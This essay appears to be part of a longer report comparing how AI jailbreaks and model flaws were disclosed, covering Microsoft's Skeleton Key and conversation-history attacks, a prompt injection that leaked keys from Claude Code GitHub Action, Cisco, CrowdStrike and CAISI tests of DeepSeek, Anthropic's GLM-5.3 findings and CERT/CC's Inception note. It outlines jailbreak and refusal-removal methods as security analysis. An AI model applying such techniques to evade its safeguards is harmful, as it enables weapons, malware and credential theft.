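Microsoft said that before publishing the post, it had shared its findings with the affected developers and updated the technology behind Copilot and its other AI products. It said it had also set Prompt Shields, an Azure filter that checks the text going into a model, to detect and block Skeleton Key, and had added the attack to PyRIT, its free tool for testing AI systems.

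However, Microsoft had already talked about the jailbreak in public. Russinovich covered it briefly at the company's Build conference in May, under the name Master Key, and by June 7 the blogger kurtsh (2024) had recommended the session in *TRAINING*. On the June 19 podcast, Russinovich explained what to ask a model for and listed several of the models that had complied. If "publication" means the blog post, the developers may have heard about the jailbreak after the audience at Build did. Since the tests began in April at the earliest, probably no developer had the full 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows for an ordinary bug.

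Microsoft's June 26 post included an example of the jailbreak's wording, which news sites reprinted. TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* described trying it on two chatbots after the announcement. Gemini gave a recipe for a Molotov cocktail and ChatGPT refused. One informal try on each is weak evidence, but Microsoft published nothing better about other companies' fixes. Microsoft probably released the wording while it still worked on at least one product from a company it had named. Neither SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details ‘Skeleton Key’ AI Jailbreak Technique* nor ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* quoted a reply from any of the six developers.

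One argument for publishing the wording is that thousands of companies build applications on these models and need it to test their own defenses. Russinovich also said on the podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed" in today's models because it comes from the way they work. If he is right, waiting longer would not have produced a complete fix, and the developers needed only enough time to block the known versions.

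Microsoft's experience with an earlier jailbreak, Crescendo, fits his view. In Crescendo, the user starts with an innocent question and moves toward the forbidden subject by asking about the model's replies, so no single message looks harmful. Earlier in 2024, Microsoft wrote that it had "quickly shared" the technique with other AI vendors, again without giving dates or the vendors' replies. In June, Russinovich said that all the major models were still susceptible, although private notice had given their developers a chance to respond.

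Microsoft could have described Skeleton Key and named the models but withheld the exact wording of the prompt for a few more weeks. Application builders could have requested the wording privately with little inconvenience, and Google would have had time to address whatever problem TechRadar encountered.

### Investor, host and seller

The post does not mention that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by 2024. Microsoft also sold the filter it recommended as protection, and through Azure it sold access to models from several of the companies on its list, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Cohere.

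These ties probably made coordination easier. OpenAI had given Microsoft early access to GPT-4 to build into Bing Chat, which had to launch within about two months. Microsoft's testers recorded jailbreaks in spreadsheets, the Bing team added its own defenses, and OpenAI used the findings to train the model. Companies that already work this way know whom to contact when one of them finds something new. As a host, Microsoft could also put a filter in front of other developers' models, which protected Azure's customers even if the developer did nothing.

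Microsoft had no comparable arrangement with Google, a direct competitor. In TechRadar's test, OpenAI's chatbot refused and Google's complied, as one would expect if notifying a partner worked better than notifying a competitor. It would take many more attempts to show that this was the reason.

The post also advertises Microsoft's products. DailyAI wrote at the time that the research was partly an opportunity to market Azure's new safety features. Microsoft recommends Azure AI Content Safety for checking both a model's inputs and its outputs, and gives its own abuse monitoring as the example of how to catch repeat offenders. It then discusses Defender for Cloud and Purview, two of its security products. General advice, such as writing clearer system messages, takes up much less space.

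Adding layers of filtering is reasonable advice if nobody can fully fix the models. But Microsoft gave no figures for how often Prompt Shields stops Skeleton Key or how often it mistakenly blocks harmless requests. Microsoft also described only its own fixes, so a customer comparing Azure with another host would have learned that Azure had a defense, but not whether other hosts did.

The choice of models is less suspicious, because Microsoft named two from its partner OpenAI, including the new GPT-4o. But it left out its own Phi models and did not say in the post whether anyone had tested them.

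### Jailbreaks since Skeleton Key

Microsoft's next major jailbreak report, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), included one of its own models, Phi-4. It describes an attack on systems that let the user's software supply the conversation history. The attacker inserts a fake reply in which the model offers forbidden material, then accepts the offer. Phi-4 complied with most of the tasks, as did models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Meta's two Llama 2 models refused all of them.

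Microsoft's report includes a table of results and the number of attempts, which its 2024 report lacked. But Microsoft counted a task as a success if any of up to five attempts worked. A model that complied 20% of the time would have about a 67% chance of getting a check mark, so the table exaggerates how reliable the attack was. Four OpenAI models also complied with a request for pipe-bomb instructions according to the post, but refused it according to the accompanying paper (Russinovich and Salem, 2025).

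Neither version mentions telling the developers first. Microsoft added the attack to PyRIT, noted that Copilot and ChatGPT were safe from it because they keep the conversation on their own servers, and recommended Azure's filters for everyone else. Advance notice would have been useful because Microsoft also proposes a fix. A company that offers its model online could sign each conversation cryptographically and reject any altered record.

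Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had removed the safety training from 15 open-weight models by OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers had each model write several answers to one fairly mild request for a fake news story. A second model gave higher scores to answers that carried out the request, and the researchers used the scores to retrain the original model. In the detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the model became more permissive in every harmful category of a standard test, including those unrelated to fake news.

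Microsoft again doesn't mention notifying the developers, and none of its own Phi models is on the list of 15. The lack of notice matters less than it did in 2025 because the method requires control of the model's parameters, so the developers had nothing to patch. They could have used a warning only to prepare for questions or change how they trained the next release.

### Flaws that developers could fix

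Microsoft kept a much better record when it found a flaw in the services around the models. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, showed that someone watching encrypted traffic to a chatbot could often tell what the conversation was about. Encryption hides the words, but the answer arrives in small pieces whose sizes and timing form a pattern. The researchers trained software to pick out questions about money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones and tested it on 28 models.

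Microsoft's researchers began notifying companies in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI had made fixes by August and Mistral by September, and Microsoft finished its own in October. Other companies declined to act, and some never answered despite repeated messages. The paper gives the number of "providers" notified as 28, but its results cover 28 models from only 11 providers, so the figure is probably a count of models.

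The Skeleton Key post lacked this information, which makes Microsoft's publicity look generous. The paper calls the responses "mixed". In its blog post on the same work, Microsoft (2025) was "pleased to report successful collaboration" and praised an "industry-wide response", although it named only four companies that had deployed protections, including itself. The post did not mention that several services had turned the researchers down.

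A DeepSeek model hosted by Microsoft had one of the worst scores in the table, 99.9%, where 100% means that the software separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Microsoft's fix adds random text to each piece of an answer to disguise the piece's length. In a test on one model, it lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit, but the paper warns that better methods could make it practical.

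In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated workflows on Microsoft-owned GitHub. A stranger could plant an indirect prompt injection in a comment on a project. Anthropic had isolated the part of the tool that runs commands, but not the part that reads files, so the agent could read a secret key from the computer's memory and pass it to the attacker.

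Microsoft reported the flaw through HackerOne on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5. Microsoft published the details and the number of the fixed version a month later, so customers had time to update first. Microsoft also disclosed that the attack got past GitHub's scanner for leaked keys, a weakness in its own product that it could have left out.

Microsoft was less even-handed about whom it named. It began the research after seeing injection attempts against tools from several vendors, but its report examines only Anthropic's product. Microsoft sells a competing agent, GitHub Copilot. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covered other researchers' work on a weakness that Copilot shared with its rivals, so a customer who switched from Claude Code to Copilot would not necessarily have been safer.

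Microsoft also publishes flaws in its own agent software. Two weeks after the Claude report, *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three minor flaws in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. Together they could let a malicious website run code through an agent that visited it. Microsoft had already fixed them.

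## Security companies and AI labs report on Chinese models

Microsoft tried Skeleton Key on models from six companies, but in 2025 three security companies each published a finding about a single developer, the Chinese startup DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released its R1 model with open weights that January. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train, and it dominated technology news for weeks. The best-supported of the three findings was about an unsecured database rather than the model.

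### Cisco's 50 prompts

In January 2025, Cisco reported that R1 had failed to block any of the harmful requests in a jailbreak test. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security startup that Cisco had bought the year before, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks. For each request, a program searched for wording that would get the model to comply, and the team checked the results with software and by hand. The assessment cost less than $50.

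The researchers ran the same test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to SecurityWeek. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported that the attack succeeded on 26% of the requests with o1 and 36% with Claude. Futurism highlighted the 96% success rate with Llama, and readers commenting under Cisco's post noticed that GPT-4o had not done much better, at 86%. Cisco put the rates in a chart but wrote in its summary only that the other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance".

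Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's own results are evidence against this. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, yet o1 resisted attacks best, while Llama 3.1, which was not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no work into safety.

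Cisco does not mention notifying DeepSeek or any of the other developers, and it quotes no reply. It recommends that companies use "third-party guardrails" and notes that the test resembled the one in AI Defense, a product Cisco sells.

### What 50 out of 50 can show

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true rate. Suppose the attack works on a share *p* of all the requests from which the researchers drew their sample. The chance that it works on 50 random requests in a row is *p*⁵⁰. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

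*p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 93% to 100%. For Llama, 48 successes out of 50 give an interval from about 86% to 99.5%. The ranges overlap, and a difference of two requests is too small to show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama. The interval for o1 runs from about 15% to 40%, so o1 was harder to jailbreak than R1.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the 50 requests, not for the choice of HarmBench. The benchmark's categories range from chemical weapons to copyright violations, and printing song lyrics counts the same as helping someone commit a poisoning. An answer that complies with a request may also be wrong, useless or easy to find with a search engine. Because HarmBench is public, a developer could train a model to refuse its 400 requests, which would improve the model's score without making it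 much safer.

Cisco counted a request as a success if any wording its program tried got R1 to comply, and it does not say how many wordings the program could try. The rate therefore measures what a persistent attacker can get, as does Microsoft's later test, which allowed up to five attempts per task. R1 might have refused many of the same 50 questions if someone had asked them plainly.

Filters around a hosted product can also change the rate. Cisco does not say whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's service or ran its own copy. The result gave businesses that planned to download R1 and build on it a good reason to add filters, but it was a poor estimate of the risk to someone using a chatbot that already had them.

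### Wiz and the unlocked database

The cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's computers in the same month. Wiz listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, looked for unusual entry points, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6, 2025, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. An outsider could also have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, copied files from the server.

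Wiz wrote that it ran no queries more intrusive than those needed to find out what the database contained. Its finding needs no sample size or comparison model because the database was either open or closed. Wiz did not report scanning any other AI company in the same way, so the finding cannot show that DeepSeek was more careless than its competitors.

Wiz says it told DeepSeek "immediately" and that DeepSeek promptly closed the database. Fortune (2025) also reported that Wiz had contacted the company. According to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*, the researchers were unsure how to reach DeepSeek and sent their information out on Wednesday. Wiz published the same day, so the disclosure window lasted less than a day. DeepSeek did not immediately answer WIRED's request for comment.

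Nobody could use Wiz's description to get in once DeepSeek had closed the database, which makes Wiz's decision to publish so soon easier to defend. But anyone who had already copied the secret keys could still try them until DeepSeek replaced them. Waiting a few more days would have given DeepSeek time to replace the keys and look for earlier intruders. Wiz, which sells cloud security and did not compete with DeepSeek, gained publicity from the week's biggest technology story, and its post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

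### CrowdStrike's politically sensitive prompts

In November, CrowdStrike, which sells protection for corporate computers, published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The paper reported that, in tests, R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a subject sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The descriptions had no bearing on the code. They sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. Another model graded the code for security on a scale from 1 to 5. The grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a CrowdStrike employee's grades for 85 of the answers.

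R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request did not describe a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, and the top of its post said the likelihood of severe flaws rose "by up to 50%". The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. A hurried reader could easily mistake the 50% figure for the share of code that was vulnerable.

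Each description produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, about 48 of those were vulnerable. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four such gaps, about half of them toward safer code. CrowdStrike called several of its results statistically significant but did not say whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code less secure.

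The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1's written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's online filters, so the refusals must come from the model's parameters.

The comparison with Western models is otherwise limited. CrowdStrike tested several but described only two, giving their size and type but not their names. It reported how often they wrote vulnerable code when the customer wasn't described, but not how much the political terms changed that rate, so readers can't tell from the post whether a Western model also writes worse code for a factory in Tibet. CrowdStrike acknowledged that other models might react badly to trigger words of their own. Uren (2025) discussed the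 study in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a title that pairs an American model with the Chinese one.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek had accidentally taught the model to associate certain names with bad things while training it to satisfy Chinese rules on political content. CrowdStrike had no direct evidence for this and offered it as one possible explanation. Its post doesn't mention notifying DeepSeek or receiving a reply. A notice could have prompted DeepSeek to check its next model for the same problem.

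### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. It published its own evaluation of DeepSeek in the fall of 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reported that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

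According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's instructions and, in simulations, send phishing messages or run malware. That ratio should be reported with the underlying rates, because an increase from 1% to 12% would affect a customer very differently than an increase from 5% to 60%.

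CAISI's results are not directly comparable with Cisco's. In Cisco's January test, an American model from Meta failed almost as completely as R1, but in the fall CAISI found a wide gap between American and Chinese models. American developers may have improved their models in the meantime. CAISI also tested different American models and used ready-made jailbreaks, which are easier to block than a program that keeps searching for new wording, as Cisco's did.

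The presentation of the DeepSeek results is open to criticism because it groups security risks with other shortcomings. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption together as areas in which DeepSeek lagged behind American models, although a high price or a small market share doesn't endanger anyone. BABL AI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. That matters to someone who wants accurate news, but it is a different problem from a stranger being able to hijack an agent.

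CADE traced the evaluation to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which requires federal testing of foreign AI systems. Under that mandate, the evaluation used American models as the standard for judging Chinese ones. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn that relying on DeepSeek was "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's department wants foreign customers to buy American AI, so it had a stake in the comparison, much as a security vendor would, though that stake is not enough to explain a gap of 94% to 8%.

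CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, had a more neutral tone. Z.ai, which calls itself Zhipu AI in China, had released GLM-5.2 with open weights three weeks earlier. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI described the safeguards' performance as mixed and noted in its summary of the report (CAISI, 2026) that they allowed the model to help develop attacks on software.

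### Anthropic tests GLM-5.3

By the summer of 2026, AI labs were also reporting on their competitors' models. Z.ai itself gave the first warning about its next model, GLM-5.3. On August 14, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security companies got access during that time.

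Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then released the weights under a license that lets people use and change the model freely.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on September 29, reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations in April because of the model's skill at hacking. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that its weak safeguards made this ability available to criminals, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

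Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On 100 tasks from one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never took full control. In another test, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. This took one day and less than an hour of an expert's attention.

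Z.ai had compared its model with the newer Mythos 5 and found a much wider gap. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's ExploitBench scores as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's technical description of the model, explains that these scores average how far the model got on 41 tasks, so they give credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Both comparisons can be right, because GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the model that alarmed Anthropic in April but was well behind Anthropic's best model by August.

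Anthropic's most important finding was that GLM-5.3's safeguards could be bypassed. According to Blanco, the model cooperated with simulated attacks 64% of the time when the researchers pretended it was in an authorized security exercise. The rate rose to 92% when they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. It reached 100% with a copy whose parameters they had edited to remove refusals, which cost about $4,400 in computing on the first try. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

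Only the 64% figure is a like-for-like test of how well the two companies' safeguards resist a deceptive user. Outsiders cannot edit Claude's weights, because Anthropic does not release them. The higher figures mostly show the effect of publishing the weights. That matters because a criminal will use whichever method works, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model more carelessly than Anthropic did. The simulation never ran any code, so it measured whether GLM-5.3 would help, not whether the attacks would have succeeded.

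Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, and its article supports the case for keeping such models closed. But others have confirmed the capability. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from September 17 that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks.

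It is less clear how much harm has followed. Blanco cites objections from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects. More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence that anything had changed, and he pointed out that most documented attacks with AI had involved closed models. Blanco replies that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model. A month is also a short time to judge by, but Lambert's point about closed models is a fair response to a company that sells one.

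Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the browser's maker, which could fix them. A private warning to Z.ai about the safeguards could have helped much less, because people had already downloaded the weights, and within days some had published copies with the refusals removed.

### Accusations of copying Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is common and legitimate, and that labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It complained that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on customers in China.

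Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, appeared first in the announcement, although it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

Outsiders cannot check this accusation about conduct as they can check a flaw in a model. Anyone with a copy of R1 can repeat Cisco's test, but only Anthropic has the account records behind its claim, apart from what other companies saw on their own systems. Anthropic described the evidence in some detail, including shared payment methods, internet addresses, and account data, some of which it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers and some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the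 model's release. The case is strong if this description is accurate, but Anthropic did not publish the records.

Coordinated disclosure does not suit such a claim either, because the accused company has no flaw to fix and an early warning would help it hide its accounts. The accused company still needs a chance to answer, but Anthropic's announcement includes no reply from any of the three companies.

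Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating "corporate law", which goes further than Anthropic's announcement did. Breaching a company's terms may lead to a lawsuit, but it isn't automatically illegal.

Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for limits on sales of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. It reasoned that Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that copying at this scale takes advanced chips. The exchange counts show how often the companies used Claude, but they do not establish this dependence, because Anthropic did not measure how much any of the companies' models improved as a result. It also argued, without testing the claim, that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

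The US government soon made the same complaint. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that said such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

### How finders treated American models

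Cisco and CAISI ran the same tests on American and Chinese models, and Cisco's results were nearly as bad for Meta as for DeepSeek. CrowdStrike did not publish enough about the Western models it tested to allow a comparison. Anthropic's staff tested their own company's models alongside a rival's and had an obvious interest in the result.

American models also fail when attacked persistently enough. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used one AI model to attack two of Anthropic's, with no human expert involved. It concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". A model that blocks a few known tricks, as Claude did in Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3, may still fail against a program that keeps trying new ones.

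DeepSeek got less notice than some American developers. Microsoft reported its finding about Claude Code privately and waited a month after Anthropic's fix before publishing, whereas Wiz published on the day it wrote to DeepSeek. This may be partly because Wiz did not know whom to write to. However, DeepSeek later sent CERT/CC a statement about a jailbreak, so it was possible to reach the company.

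A developer's nationality seems to have made little difference to whether researchers warned it before publishing test results about its models. Cisco does not mention warning DeepSeek, Meta or OpenAI, and IBM's post on hypnotized chatbots does not mention warning OpenAI or Google. Researchers have generally warned developers about software vulnerabilities, but have often published jailbreak results without doing so.

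### Results that still apply

DeepSeek closed the database in January 2025, so Wiz's finding no longer applies. Cisco's and CrowdStrike's results still hold for anyone running the original R1, because DeepSeek cannot patch downloaded copies.

In *Security Stress Test*, the research organization FAR.AI found that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model also worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Cisco's broad conclusion about weak safeguards therefore still applies to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's figures cover only R1 and a smaller model derived from it, so a company choosing a newer model for writing code would have to repeat the experiment.

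The American results in the 2025 comparisons have become outdated faster than the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, so Cisco's figures of 26% and 36% are not useful estimates for the models they sell now.

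## Two jailbreaks, eight AI services and one coordinator

By the spring of 2025, two independent researchers, David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle, had each found a jailbreak that worked on chatbots from many competing companies. They reported the jailbreaks to CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center that passes reports between finders and developers. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, Vulnerability Note VU#667211), published on April 25, gives the date CERT/CC notified each of seven developers. IBM, Microsoft and Cisco left such dates out of their own jailbreak reports.

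### What a coordinator does

CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors its notes. A finder has to file only one report with CERT/CC. Under its disclosure policy, CERT/CC forwards the report to the affected developers as soon as it practically can, along with the finder's name unless the finder objects. It may also tell outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, and developers whose products are not vulnerable, if it trusts them and they can help. It negotiates the publication date where necessary, credits the finder, and publishes the developers' statements, including those that dispute its assessment.

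The center's 45-day deadline is older than most of the companies in this case. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported the new policy in October 2000. One critic told Government Technology that waiting for a fix helped the "bad guys", who don't need 45 days. CERT/CC answers that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

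A coordinator may also get a reply when a finder can't. According to SC Media, Kuszmar found an earlier ChatGPT jailbreak, Time Bandit, in November 2024 and tried to reach OpenAI directly before he turned to CERT/CC. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported that various US authorities had not listened to him either. CERT/CC's note on Time Bandit, published in January 2025, included thanks from an OpenAI spokesperson and reported that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. Press interest may have helped too, since journalists at BleepingComputer had tried the jailbreak.

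### What the two jailbreaks did

In Kuszmar's jailbreak, called Inception, the user asks a chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the chatbot has no safety rules. IBM's nested games, also called Inception, have a similar structure, but Lee used them to make a model lie, while Kuszmar used his jailbreak to get forbidden content. In Liddle's jailbreak, the user asks how the chatbot should *not* answer a question, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden requests.

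CERT/CC listed eight services that Inception affected: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of them except Meta AI. Nearly the same wording worked across the affected services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

The center did not publish success rates, the number of attempts or the model versions. The note is good evidence that the jailbreaks transferred, but it tells readers little about how well they worked on any one product. Claude, for example, could have complied every time or once in fifty tries.

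### Fifty days' notice for OpenAI and 17 for X

| Developer | Notified in 2025 | Notice before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 days | Dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 days | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 days | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

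CERT/CC tells developers that it generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact them. The five companies that heard on March 6 got 50 days, Meta got 38 and X got 17. To give X the full 45 days, CERT/CC would have had to wait until May 23, by which time the first five companies would have known about the problem for 78 days. A single publication date is unfair to whichever company hears last, but separate dates would not work, because the first publication would reveal the attack on all of them.

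CERT/CC does not explain why X was notified 33 days after OpenAI. The finders may have tried Grok later than the other chatbots, or CERT/CC may have had trouble finding the right person to contact. CERT/CC also gives only one notification date per developer, so it is unclear whether each company learned of both jailbreaks at once.

The missing entry for Microsoft is harder to excuse. CERT/CC put Copilot on both lists of affected services but has no record of notifying Microsoft. Microsoft might have heard from OpenAI, whose models Copilot used, or from CERT/CC through some other route. If nobody told Microsoft, CERT/CC missed one of the largest companies involved, even though its job as coordinator is to notify everyone.

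The center also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement. In the other six entries, CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement and listed the product's status as "Unknown". Some companies may have described their fixes informally, but a customer can't tell from the note which chatbots were fixed. CERT/CC revised the note four days after publication but didn't resolve the contradiction.

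### DeepSeek's objection

CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the services that both jailbreaks affected, but marked it "Not Affected" by Inception and "Unknown" for the other jailbreak. The conflict probably comes from DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek wrote that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received were hallucinated, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", though it promised to keep improving the model's protection.

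DeepSeek is probably right about the hallucinations. It can compare the supposed system prompt with the real one, which outsiders can't do, and chatbots readily invent such details. But in the published note, CERT/CC complained that users could get help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware. It did not allege a leak. DeepSeek did not dispute the complaint, and more or less conceded it by calling the attack a jailbreak.

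The distinction matters for the repair, because DeepSeek might have been able to permanently fix a leak of private data, while a blocked jailbreak may work again when reworded. The wide reach of the two jailbreaks also gives DeepSeek's view some support, since an attack that works on seven other companies' products is unlikely to depend on anything specific to DeepSeek's architecture. CERT/CC can still be right that the weakness is systemic, if all eight companies train their models to refuse in similar ways and that training fails in similar ways.

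The label "Not Affected" doesn't make sense on either view. A customer who skimmed the entries would conclude that DeepSeek ran the only safe service, when it was only the one company whose answer CERT/CC had published.

### Why publish a low-severity finding

CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as "low severity on their own". Its policy lets it decline a report based on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether its involvement would help. Here the severity was low, but the scope was very wide and no single developer was in a position to warn the others. CERT/CC argued that a determined attacker was more likely to abuse the jailbreaks because they were systemic, and that using a well-known chatbot can let an attacker hide malicious activity behind a legitimate service.

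A person who wants malware needs only one chatbot that complies, so eight vulnerable chatbots are hardly worse than one. For the same reason, a fix by one company achieves little. If OpenAI blocks a jailbreak and Mistral doesn't, the attacker switches to Mistral. The benefit comes mostly when the last of the popular services blocks the jailbreak, so the companies need to hear about it at roughly the same time.

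CERT/CC kept the risk of publication low by describing each technique in a few sentences without printing a prompt. Microsoft had printed an example of Skeleton Key's wording the year before. Because CERT/CC left out the prompts, companies building their own chatbots could not copy a test from the note.

### When a finder tells only one company

Stanford researcher Ruth Appel explained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that flaws in one AI system often turn up in others with similar training data or architectures. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads Carnegie Mellon University's AI security response team, said in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report flaws are not looking across all the developers and the companies that build on their models. She wants those companies to hear about flaws as well.

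The developer that receives the report has little reason to warn its rivals, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so.

A bug bounty can make it harder to warn every affected company. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) examined the programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. Participants have to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may legally warn a second developer, so a finder who accepts payment from one company could lose the right to tell the other seven.

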